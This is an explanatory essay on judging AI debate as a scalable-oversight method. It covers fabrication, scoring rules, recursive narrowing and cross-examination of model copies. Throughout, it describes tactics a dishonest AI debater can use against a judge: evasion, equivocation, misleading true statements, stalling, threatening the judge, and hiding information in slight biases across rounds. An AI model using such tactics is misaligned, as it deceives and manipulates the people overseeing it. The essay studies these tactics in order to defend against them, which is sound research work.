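Assuming that one debater is perfectly honest means setting *h* to zero. The probability then becomes 100% for any fault, so a judge who counted the careless misquotation as misleading would be as certain about it as about the fabrication.

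The formula also shows how false accusations weaken true ones. If dishonest debaters frame their opponents so well that 20% of honest debaters appear to the judge to have fabricated something, an apparent fabrication raises the probability only to 60%. If the judge finds that both Alice and Bob have fabricated sources, the two findings cancel out and the judge is back at 50%.

In Grennan's procedure, discrediting Bob only removed the support that his word had added. A fabrication can do more damage here because one debater must have the wrong answer, and that debater has more need to fabricate, but it is still only one piece of evidence. Suppose the judge had seen a notice from the passport office and was 90% sure that Bob was right, or odds of 9 to 1. The fabrication is ten times as common among dishonest debaters as among honest ones, so the odds fall to 9 to 10, or about 47%. This judge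 would now be undecided, whereas a judge who assumed that honest debaters never fabricate would rule for Alice.

The inference is weaker if debaters choose their own answers. Both could sincerely believe their answers, and Bob might have fabricated a source to support his.

### Why a fair estimate can be a poor deterrent

The rates in the table will also change during training. If judges punish fabricated sources heavily enough, dishonest debaters will fabricate less. Suppose their rate falls to 3%, the same as for honest debaters. A fabrication is then no evidence of which answer is right, and a judge who rules only on the answer should stay at 50%. But then fabrication goes unpunished, and dishonest debaters have a reason to fabricate more often again. To deter lies, a judge may have to punish them even when they are no longer evidence about the answer.

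Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, made a related objection to judges who report their honest opinion. If both debaters argue badly, as they will early in training, catching one in a lie is weak evidence about which is right. The judge's opinion therefore barely changes, and the debater who caught the lie gets little reward for a skill that debate depends on.

Demski also considered a rule that the first debater to say something false loses. Under this rule, debaters are safest when they say very little. Bob could insist that the passport will arrive and refuse to explain why, which would leave Alice with nothing to refute. In the discussion under Demski's post, Christiano replied that a debater who justifies a claim should beat one who doesn't. The judge would then have to penalize refusing to explain as well as lying.

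The two instructions may lead to similar verdicts when the lie is obvious. Michael and colleagues never told their judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually ruled strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. The researchers expect this habit to become more useful as debaters improve. This fits the formula, because stronger honest debaters should make fewer mistakes, which lowers *h*. But the habit doesn't solve the problem of deterrence if dishonest debaters also become more careful.

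In its autumn 2023 update on debate research, the AI company Anthropic described training the judge as well. The judge works with a fixed population of debaters on questions whose answers the experimenters know, and learns which norms lead to accurate verdicts. Such a judge could learn that fabrication, unlike careless misquotation, usually accompanies a wrong answer. It would have to keep learning, though, because new debaters may have different habits.

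Michael and colleagues also suggest that future experiments could let judges announce before a debate that they will penalise lies as heavily as possible. Researchers could then compare how accurate verdicts are with and without the announcement.

### Overclaiming

A debater can mislead by exaggerating as well as by inventing facts. Suppose the evidence shows that passports like this one arrive on time in 98% of cases. Alice says 98% and Bob says 99.99%. If the judge favors whichever forecast is closer to the outcome, Bob wins whenever the passport arrives on time, which happens in 98% of cases. Barnes and Christiano use the same figures in *Debate update* to show that training debaters to win as often as possible would make them dishonest.

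They solve this by rewarding debaters with a proper scoring rule, which gives a person the best average score for stating the probability they actually believe. One example is the logarithmic score. Each debater scores the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, whether the passport arrives or not. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Stated probability | Score if the passport arrives | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
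|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (Alice) | −0.0202 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% (Bob) | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

Over 100 debates, Bob scores about 0.02 more than Alice in each of the 98 where the passport arrives, or about 2 points in total. He scores about 5.3 less than her in each of the other two, or about 10.6 points in total. His average is lower even though he wins far more often, so a debater trained to maximise its average score would learn to say 98%.

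This works for any probability. If the true probability is *p* and a debater states *q*, the average score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. Stating a *q* above or below *p* reduces the average.

To apply the scoring rule, somebody has to settle whether the claim was true. If the judge wrongly decides that the passport arrived, the rule rewards Bob for exaggerating. The rule also relies on rare failures to penalize exaggeration. Over 50 debates, there is roughly a 36% chance that every passport arrives, and Bob would then score higher than Alice.

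Scoring probabilities also helps distinguish an honest mistake from a misleading claim. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. If Alice says 98% and the passport is late, she was unlucky and hasn't misled anybody. Irving and colleagues would also reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Without this condition, both debaters could avoid every penalty by claiming not to know.

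The distinction matters because models may exaggerate without meaning to deceive. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models debated policy questions and privately rated their chances of winning. Their average rating rose from 73% to 83% during the debates, though it should have been 50%. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their chances were exactly 50%, their ratings still rose to 57%. These ratings concern winning, not the truth of particular claims, but they suggest that a judge shouldn't assume an overconfident debater is lying. A scoring rule can penalise overconfidence without requiring the judge to decide whether it was deliberate.

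### What courts do with lying witnesses

Courts face a similar problem with witnesses. The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". Taken literally, it would require jurors to throw out all of a witness's testimony because of one lie, much as the multiplication rule threw out all of Bob's arguments. US courts that still use the maxim generally allow jurors to do this but don't require it, and they limit it to deliberate lies about something important to the case.

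The US Federal Rules of Evidence also limit attacks on witnesses. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its value as proof. Rule 608 allows testimony that a witness has a reputation for being untruthful, or testimony from somebody who knows the witness and considers them untruthful. But apart from certain criminal convictions, lawyers generally can't introduce outside evidence of particular past acts just to show that the witness is untruthful. The judge may still let them ask the witness about such acts during cross-examination.

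A debate protocol could borrow from this by excluding stories about Bob's lies in other debates but allowing proof that he invented the passport office's promise. The promise bears directly on the disputed claim, so the judge needs to know that the office never made it.

The comparison with a trial has limits. A trial judge can keep prejudicial evidence from the jury, while the judge in an AI debate usually hears an accusation before deciding whether it is relevant. Debaters also act as both lawyer and witness, making the arguments and often supplying the facts. Michael and colleagues report that critics of adversarial trials say, among other things, that results depend on the lawyers' skill and tricks, and that hostile handling of witnesses can distort the facts. Self-play would remove much of the difference in skill. The researchers consider it an open question whether weighing two hostile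 versions of the facts leads to the truth.

### Requiring direct answers

Penalties for lying don't stop a debater from evading questions. In their early physics debates, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. Michael and colleagues found that honest debaters can also fail to respond. In 21% of the human debates with wrong verdicts, the honest debater hadn't engaged with the opponent's arguments. Judges also rated GPT-4 worse than people at engaging with an opponent, giving it 1.6 on a five-point scale and people 2.5.

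A judging rubric can require debaters to answer each other directly. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, debaters had to quote the opponent's exact claim before rebutting it. The rubric also covered the quality of the evidence, the logic, the comparison of the two cases, and whether a debater had "dropped" an argument by failing to answer it.

The quotation requirement should help with credibility attacks. If Alice wants to say that Bob invented a promise, she has to quote the passage where he did so, and the judge can check whether she represents him fairly. "Bob makes things up" would not satisfy the requirement, because it doesn't respond to any specific statement of his.

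Penalising dropped arguments is riskier. If Bob makes ten weak points and Alice has room to answer only three, she is penalised for dropping the other seven, so Bob gains by making even more. Irving and colleagues reject this feature of competitive debating because they want a debater to be able to win by exposing one flaw. A narrower rule could require Bob to answer the objection Alice considers most important. He then couldn't evade that objection, and he wouldn't be rewarded for making more points. We can't tell from the policy debates which rule produces more accurate verdicts, because the questions had no agreed correct answers.

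A rubric may also lead the judge to reward good debating when the answer is still in doubt. According to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who thinks one debater was clearer, was more cooperative and answered every point should still be confident in that debater's answer only after hearing a fully satisfactory reason to believe it. In this proposal, rewards depend on the judge's confidence, so a 75% verdict for one debater gives that debater a small gain and the other a small loss. If Alice has answered everything Bob said but hasn't shown when the passport will arrive, the judge can stay close to 50%, and she gains very little.

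## Narrowing the debate to one disputed claim

A careful judge stays undecided until somebody shows when the passport will arrive. But a debater who expects to lose on that point would rather talk about something else, so the judge may never find out. Barnes and colleagues had this problem in their debates between people at OpenAI, and responded with rules that narrow a debate, round by round, to one small claim.

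### The physics debates

The researchers wanted rules under which a physicist advising a layperson would earn the most by being right. They hoped similar rules would work for training AI systems.

In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew less physics than either of them. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse people anyway. One concerns an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? (It stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water, then melts into that same amount of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.)

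Some puzzles proved unsuitable. Videos show how a falling slinky behaves, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why, so the debaters could argue only from the videos. Other puzzles were so loosely worded that the "wrong" answer was defensible. In their 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", who explains what the puzzle means without seeing the debate or knowing the answer.

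The first debates were close to the format that Irving and colleagues had proposed, with the two sides alternating free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with how well they did before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, so the researchers switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the results weren't reliable.

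The researchers then replaced the baselines with a target that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. This was quicker to measure than a small statistical advantage. It also matched their goal of a debate format that puts dishonest debaters at an obvious and systematic disadvantage. Neither write-up reports that any format reached the target.

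### How free text let dishonest debaters escape

Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, so honest debaters often couldn't keep the discussion on the flaw they had found. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both sides only repeated the most appealing part of their case in slightly different words.

For example, in one exchange about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, and asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant. The same reply included a new question about why the honest debater gave the same answer for two icebergs of different densities.

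Barnes and colleagues describe this as playing for time and trying to take control of the discussion. Taken alone, though, the reply is reasonable, because people often need to ask what a question means. A judge who finds the physics confusing can't tell real confusion from pretence. The honest debater could truthfully accuse the opponent of dodging, but the judge would then have to decide who was dodging, and the ice would still be unexplained.

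In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described listening to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand at all, each saying that the other has made a mistake. However closely you listen, you don't know whose argument to examine, so as a judge you have little to go on except which physicist seems more trustworthy.

Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by breaking a puzzle down in a misleading way, then making a series of true statements that led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking such an argument than when they presented their own. The researchers also worried that speaking first or last could be an advantage, so they wanted both sides to write at the same time and have the same opportunities to build and attack arguments.

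### The structured rules

The rules that came out of the 2019 work run as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write their arguments simultaneously, giving two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, must fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words.
2. Each debater then objects to the other's argument. An objection can target a particular supporting claim or the argument's overall structure, meaning whether the supporting claims prove what they are supposed to prove. All of a debater's objections together must also fit into 250 characters.
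3. For each objection, the debater on the receiving end either concedes or challenges it. Conceded objections become part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, with one debater defending the original claim and the other defending the objection. This step is the recursion.
5. Each new round reduces a depth limit by one. The debate ends when the limit reaches zero or when no challenged objections remain.
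6. The judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

These rules make it harder to evade an objection. A debater who receives one has to concede or challenge it, and can't reply with a new question. A challenged objection may become the only topic of the next round.

### From nine primes to one interval

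Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a claim anyone can check. The dishonest debater says there are nine prime numbers up to 20, but there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

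To defend the total of nine, the dishonest debater has to say where the primes are. There are four from 11 to 20, so there would have to be five up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10, and they debate this count in round two.

The dishonest debater now needs five primes up to 10, and can get them by counting 5 twice. There are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7) if that phrase includes 5 itself. But the honest debater has already used cross-examination, which means questioning an earlier copy of the opponent, to ask what "between" means. The copy answered that it means above 5 and no higher than 10, so the honest debater can object that this interval contains only one prime, 7.

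The judge now has only five numbers to check. Six, eight and ten are even and nine is three times three, so only seven is prime and the honest debater wins. If the dishonest debater had included 5 in the interval, it would have contained two primes, but adding three and two would have counted 5 twice. The honest debater would then have objected to the structure of the argument instead.

A general accusation is of little use in this last round. If the dishonest debater says "my opponent always undercounts", nine is still divisible by three, so it isn't prime. The honest debater doesn't need to call the opponent a liar either, because the judge can see that the count is wrong. The accusation also doesn't naturally fit the rules, because it isn't an objection to a supporting claim or to the structure of the argument. Adding it to "there are two primes between 5 and 10" would use up some of the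 250 characters without making that statement more accurate.

Narrowing works quickly because each round can cut the disputed range in half. Eighteen rounds can reduce a million numbers to fewer than four. This speed depends on the honest debater knowing which half contains the mistake. If neither debater knows, the method can fail.

Counting primes is also an unusually favorable example because anyone can check the last step. Narrowing gives the judge an easier question, but the judge may still be unable to answer it. For example, a physics debate may end with a claim about how much water an iceberg displaces, and a judge who can't settle that claim may still fall back on which debater seems more honest. The 2019 instructions somewhat encourage this, because under them a debater caught lying should lose.

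### Misleading implications and endless repetition

The structured rules left some ways to mislead a judge, and Barnes and Christiano describe repairs for two of them.

The "meta-debate" is for arguments in which every claim is true but the overall impression is false. Suppose Bob says that the expedited passport service takes two weeks and that the judge's flight is in three weeks. Both statements are true, but the service handles only renewals, and the judge has never had a passport. If Alice must pick one of Bob's statements to dispute, she can't pick a false one.

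The repair adds a question to every round: given everything both sides have said in this round, which answer is better? Alice can choose this question as the topic of the next round and explain there that the service doesn't accept first-time applicants. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure, but the meta-debate guarantees a chance to raise them. It also lets Alice supply the missing fact without accusing Bob of deception, and the judge can decide about the passport without deciding whether Bob left the fact out on purpose.

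The other repair deals with stalling. If the protocol picks a debater at random to choose the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time they are picked. A depth limit would eventually stop the repetition, but perhaps before the debate had reached anything the judge could decide.

Barnes and Christiano therefore make debaters give up a small part of their score to pick the next topic. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater picks. If both are, one of them is selected at random to pick, and if neither is, the debate ends.

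The payment relies on the debaters, unlike the judge, knowing whose argument contains the mistake. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater can afford to pay several times, because tracing the mistake to something obvious wins the debate and recovers the payments. A dishonest debater who keeps paying to search an honest argument never finds a mistake, and so never recovers them. Barnes was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest victories, because nobody can use debates that constantly end in draws.

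The size of the deduction for each choice matters a good deal. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and each choice deducts 0.05. An honest debater who needs four rounds to expose a mistake finishes with 0.8. But a dishonest debater who would otherwise lose could add up to 19 pointless rounds and still score better than a loss if the debate then ended in a draw. A larger deduction discourages this, but it also penalizes honest debaters for long searches. At 0.05 per choice, an honest debater who wins after all 18 halvings in the search through a million numbers finishes with only 0.1. Doubling the deduction would reduce that score to −0.8.

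### How much of this the researchers tested

The researchers saw free text fail in actual debates. When they ran structured debates, they found that ambiguous wording also caused problems there, so they added cross-examination. There is much less evidence that the new rules work.

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing. People pretended to be AI debaters and played to win, and the researchers changed the rules when something went wrong. They did most of this among themselves, because the early formats still had many failures that were easy to find. In one debate, Barnes played both sides.

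This was a sensible way to find faults quickly, but a poor way to measure how well the final rules worked. The write-ups don't show how often judges decided structured debates correctly, or compare structured debates with free-text ones on the same questions. Barnes and Christiano present the meta-debate and the recursion payments as solutions, but give no separate results for either. In the interview, Barnes said the team thought it had fixed the problem of debates not focusing on the right thing. Barnes had watched many of these debates, so this opinion deserves some weight, but nobody else can check it against numbers.

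Workers hired online as judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the 2020 team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly. Applicants also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate puzzles would be hard for them. Any success the rules had with these judges might not carry over to less careful ones.

### What narrowing costs

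Separating a small piece of an argument from the rest removes the context that gave it meaning. For example, debaters may use "the iceberg" to include the air bubble in one round and exclude it in another, and a judge who sees only one of those rounds won't notice. Under the 2019 rules, the judge could look back at earlier rounds, and debaters could number a passage and refer to it later to save space. In the version Barnes described to Filan, the judge sees only a question, two answers, and the smaller questions and answers that support each side.

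The choice of topic can also decide the debate. Barnes argued that judges shouldn't make this choice, because they would only be guessing where the mistake was. The 2019 team hadn't settled on a method and let the dishonest debater choose, as a deliberately harsh test. In theory, an honest debater who concedes every valid objection and raises only valid ones should survive this test, because they are right about everything still in dispute. But the opponent can pick the point that the judge is most likely to get wrong. This rule is also usable only in experiments, because in real training nobody knows in advance which debater is dishonest.

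The final verdict rests on one small point, so an honest debater can lose over a badly chosen detail. Barnes and Christiano give a partial honest argument, with more than 20 questions and answers, for a correct conclusion about three icebergs. According to a note beside it, the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on question nine, because the argument's writer hadn't thought hard enough about which quotations would be available to support it. The honest debater would have had to reorganize that part of the argument.

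Winning on a small point also doesn't prove that the honest debater's whole answer is right. Once the judge sees that there is one prime between 5 and 10, they know the dishonest count was wrong, but the honest debater might still have missed a prime somewhere else. To accept eight as the total, the judge has to assume, as in the holiday debate, that a strong opponent would have attacked any other mistake.

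Concessions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. When a debate ended with every objection conceded, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that those objections were probably valid and that there were no obvious objections to anything else, though they were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. Any objection that gives them a better chance is worth raising, even if it is false. The honest debater should challenge it only if that is more likely to win the debate than conceding. An honest debater who is comfortably ahead may therefore concede a false objection because it does no harm, and the judge would then wrongly treat it as probably valid.

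### Ways off the topic that remain

By 2020, the debaters had switched from arguing about whether claims were true to arguing about which of two answers to a question was better. The researchers made this change because some statements have no clear truth value, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king. The change also lets an unsure debater defeat an overconfident one by showing that "probably" is a better answer than "certainly".

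A "better" answer can also mean one that would do more good if chosen. Barnes told Filan about a team in American policy debate that argued the judge should choose its answer because doing so would make policy debate more engaging and so benefit students. An AI debater could similarly argue that choosing its answer would have good consequences. Barnes didn't want to forbid such arguments, because people will also want to ask AI systems what they ought to do, and consequences matter for those questions. But a judge who accepts such an argument on a question about primes or icebergs is no longer answering that question.

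A debater might also persuade the judge to abandon the rules. Barnes admitted that the team had mostly assumed judges would follow their instructions. She and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had considered a debater who ignores the topic and tells the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer. Narrowing the debate to one claim does not help if the judge gives in to this.

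Barnes hoped that short statements would leave little room for manipulation, and she suggested further protections for future protocols, which the team had not tried. People other than the judge could watch for suspicious messages, and the rules could ban kinds of rhetoric that seem harmful. The debaters could also hold a separate debate about whether an argument used a dubious method of persuasion. This would treat an accusation of manipulation like any other disputed claim, so Alice would have to identify the passage she objected to and defend her objection against Bob's reply.

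## Cross-examination and proof of inconsistency

Narrowing a debate to one claim helps only if the claim keeps the same meaning throughout. In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues found that it often didn't. Suppose Bob, the dishonest debater, argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. But X has two meanings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. If Alice, the honest debater, challenges X, Bob uses the first meaning, and if she challenges the step from X to Y, he uses the second. His argument fails on either meaning, but he never has to defend both X and the step to Y using the same one.

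The researchers compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If X had only two meanings, Alice could ask Bob which one he intended. The problem becomes serious when defining X precisely would take more text than the judge can read. However Bob then clarifies X, he can still use the ambiguity that remains.

### What "the iceberg" means

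In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble was floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. (An object's displacement is the amount of water it pushes aside.)

To see the trick, suppose the iceberg has a 20-litre bubble below the waterline and 100 litres of ice, which weigh about as much as 92 litres of water. As in the ice-cube puzzle, the iceberg's total displacement depends only on its weight.

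| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 72 litres | 92 litres |
| Air | 20 litres | 0 litres |
| Total | 92 litres | 92 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases from 72 to 92 litres, but the water level stays the same because the ice has only taken the place of the air. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would raise the water level, but its displacement doesn't increase.

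Alice could try to explain that Bob needs the total to rise but has only shown that the ice's share rises. Barnes and colleagues found that explanations like this didn't work reliably. They expected more trouble with harder concepts, since volume and displacement are relatively easy for a judge to understand.

### Questioning a saved copy

Their solution was cross-examination, an idea inspired by a conversation with Chelsea Voss. It works as follows:

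1. Alice picks something Bob wrote earlier, which can be a claim, an objection or an answer from a previous cross-examination. She writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of Bob from the moment just after he wrote that text. The copy knows nothing about the rest of the debate and can't communicate with other copies.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
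4. Alice can ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to use.
5. She can then show the judge the question and the chosen answer in place of an argument. The transcript states whose copy answered.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge only spends time on the answer Alice shows.

In the iceberg debate, Alice asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. There are three possible results:

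- **Only the ice.** Alice accepts that this displacement increases, and attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. The total matters for that, and Bob's claim isn't about the total.
- **The ice and the air.** Alice attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more. The air doesn't sink lower, because it escapes.
- **Neither, or no answer.** Alice rephrases the question to deal with Bob's complaint. If he keeps avoiding it, she shows the judge one of his evasive replies.

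A copy of Bob can't choose whichever meaning would help him later, because it doesn't know which part of his argument Alice will attack. If the copies answer consistently, Bob is committed to one meaning and Alice knows where to find the flaw. If they give different answers, she can show the judge the contradiction.

This makes an attack on conduct much more relevant to the disputed claim. "Bob keeps changing his story" might only make the judge distrust Bob. "Bob said he meant only the ice, so he hasn't shown that the total rises" gives the judge a reason to reject his argument about the water. The judge doesn't have to decide whether Bob was lying or confused.

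Cross-examination also lets debaters establish what they agree on. Alice can ask Bob at the start whether floating ice displaces its own weight in water, and quote his "yes" if he later denies it.

### Evasive answers

Bob's best option may be to say as little as possible. If Alice asks whether a claim is true, he might reply that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues argue that he then shouldn't be able to use that claim in his argument, because Alice can show the judge that he refused to endorse it. But he will eventually need some specific claims to make a case.

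Removing the part of Bob's argument that he won't explain is a better response to evasion than calling him evasive and asking the judge to distrust him, because it leaves the rest of his argument alone. But some questions are badly framed. If Alice asks whether the iceberg's "weight" changes, an honest debater might ask whether she means its mass times gravity or the force it exerts downwards, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air holds it up a little. A judge who doesn't know the difference could mistake a careful answer for evasion.

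The researchers were hopeful about cross-examination but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They said it seemed to help in practice but gave no figures.

### Why copies make debate more powerful in theory

Without cross-examination, optimal play in the mathematical version of debate can solve problems up to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This limit matters because the judge must be able to read what the debaters are arguing about.

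Suppose Bob falsely claims that a computation of 2ⁿ steps ends in a certain state. Alice can find the mistake by halving, as in the debate about primes. Bob states the computer's halfway state, Alice challenges the half that contains the mistake, and after *n* halvings only one step is left. But if the computer's memory is too large for the judge to read, Bob can only describe the halfway state vaguely. As in the iceberg problem, his description then has more than one possible meaning, here exponentially many, so he can have one exact state in mind when he defends the first half and another when he defends the second.

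With cross-examination, Alice can ask a copy of Bob from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state of the computation. That copy doesn't know which half she will challenge, so Bob has in effect committed himself to a complete, unwritten record of the computation. Alice follows the record to a single incorrect step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Bob defends the step, he loses. If he claims that one of the bits was different, Alice keeps asking the early copy for that bit until she gets an answer that contradicts him.

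Barnes and colleagues conclude that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long but can be checked by a computer in exponential time. The judge still reads only a short transcript, because the copies can answer questions about the rest of the solution.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know which half contains the mistake and what Bob's copies will say, and no real model can track 2ⁿ steps for large *n*. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore suggests that the extra power from cross-examination may make very little practical difference.

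*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a more realistic version of debate. One debater writes out all the steps of the task, the other points to an alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power while using only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, but the result covers only tasks that a person could in principle check by reading every step.

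One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, so human raters look at that study, without having to consider which debater seems more honest. If close to 75% of them see the flaw, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob does.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use "cross-examination" for this method of writing everything out and pointing to one mistake, without questioning any copies. They calculate that the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a computation with *s* elementary operations, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

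A debater can also pass these checks and still mislead. In the caffeine example, the raters' verdict allows a small margin of error, so Alice could shift every estimate slightly and still win with the correct answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that such shifts can convey information about some other matter, and that the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking several rounds together, because a small bias that persists is easier to detect across rounds than in a single one.

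### Ten questions and one chosen answer

In the theoretical argument, Bob's early copy gives the answer Alice needs more than half the time, so if she asks ten times, she has at least a 99.9% chance of getting it. This is a good reason to allow repeated questions, but Bob can also use them against Alice.

Suppose an honest model gives a stray answer that contradicts its argument 5% of the time. (This rate is only an illustration.) If each answer is independent, the chance of at least one contradiction in ten is

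1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Bob can show the judge that one answer and leave out the nine good ones. If the judge assumes honest debaters never contradict themselves, this could cause Alice to lose two debates in five.

How much the contradiction should count depends on what the judge sees. Suppose that a dishonest debater contradicts itself in half of its answers, and that the judge starts at 50%. The formula used earlier for fabricated sources then gives these results:

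| What the judge sees | Chance if the debater is honest | Chance if the debater is dishonest | Probability that the debater is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction in reply to a single question | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| A contradiction picked from ten answers | 40% | 99.9% | 71% |
| All ten answers, with exactly one contradiction | 32% | 1% | 3% |

A judge who is shown one contradictory answer chosen from ten, and treats it as typical, will be far too confident that the debater is dishonest. If the judge sees all ten answers, a single contradiction is good evidence of honesty, because a debater who contradicts itself half the time would very rarely do so only once in ten.

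Showing the judge all ten answers could take 2,000 characters, when a whole argument gets only 250. A tally such as "nine copies said the ice and the air, and one said only the ice" would be shorter, but somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing. A commenter on the researchers' post gave the example of one copy saying "dog" and another saying "canine", which may or may not matter in a particular debate. The tally also wouldn't help much against a careful liar. If dishonest debaters contradicted themselves only 10% of the time, a single contradiction in ten answers would leave the judge only about 55% confident that the debater was dishonest.

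The 40% figure also depends on the answers being independent. Honest models probably make most of their slips on a few confusing questions. Repeating a clear question would then produce fewer contradictions than the calculation suggests, but Bob could look for a confusing question to repeat.

One safeguard would be to let the questioned debater choose a single meaning of an ambiguous term and keep it for the rest of the debate. Suppose Alice argues that the iceberg's displacement stays the same, so the water level does too, and one of her copies mistakenly says that she meant only the ice. She can correct this to the ice and the air, and her whole argument still works. Bob can't fix his argument this way, because it fails under both meanings. The judge would then decide whether the whole argument works under any single meaning, which is closer to the disputed claim than whether a debater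 ever slipped.

### Substitutes for copying people

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes.

The first is backtracking. If Bob answers a question differently from how Alice expected, the debate returns to the round she asked about. Bob confirms his answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to make different moves. Once they finish a debate without backtracking, each has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as if both had committed to their answers in advance. Backtracking relies on good faith, because a debater who is losing could backtrack forever.

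The second uses teams of two. While Alice and Bob debate, their partners wait outside. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the later debate, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement at issue, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

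The researchers hadn't tested this version, and commenters quickly found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with a 30% chance of winning could raise it to 50% by making a baseless challenge. One commenter suggested asking only yes-or-no questions, with Alice winning if Bob and his partner disagree. But Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree, or Bob and his partner could agree to answer "yes" to everything.

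The team version also lets Alice win without returning to the iceberg question. If she shows that Bob changed his answer, the debate ends without the judge finding out whether the water spills over.

### Language models

Language models are easy to copy. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023, a developer can run the same model several times, or remove the later messages from its context before asking the question. If the model planned its argument in private notes, the copy should probably keep the notes written up to that point. Without them, an honest model might contradict itself because it can't recover what it meant.

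As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how this kind of cross-examination affects judge accuracy when language models debate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this method among the alternative protocols in a call for research on complexity theory. A useful first experiment would measure how often honest models contradict themselves when questioned, since the value of a chosen answer depends heavily on that rate.

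Training might also never settle on a stable strategy, since Barnes and colleagues think that cross-examination, described as a game, has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater does best when all its copies choose the same meaning and its opponent can't predict which one. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they can't coordinate in secret, because any method that helps them match also helps their opponents predict the move.

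### Cross-examination in policy debate

American policy debate has long used cross-examination. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitor, describes the format. Two teams of two debaters give four speeches per team, and a three-minute cross-examination follows each of the first four speeches of the round. The questioner tries to expose errors, deception and bad citations. The post recommends that AI researchers consider borrowing this structure.

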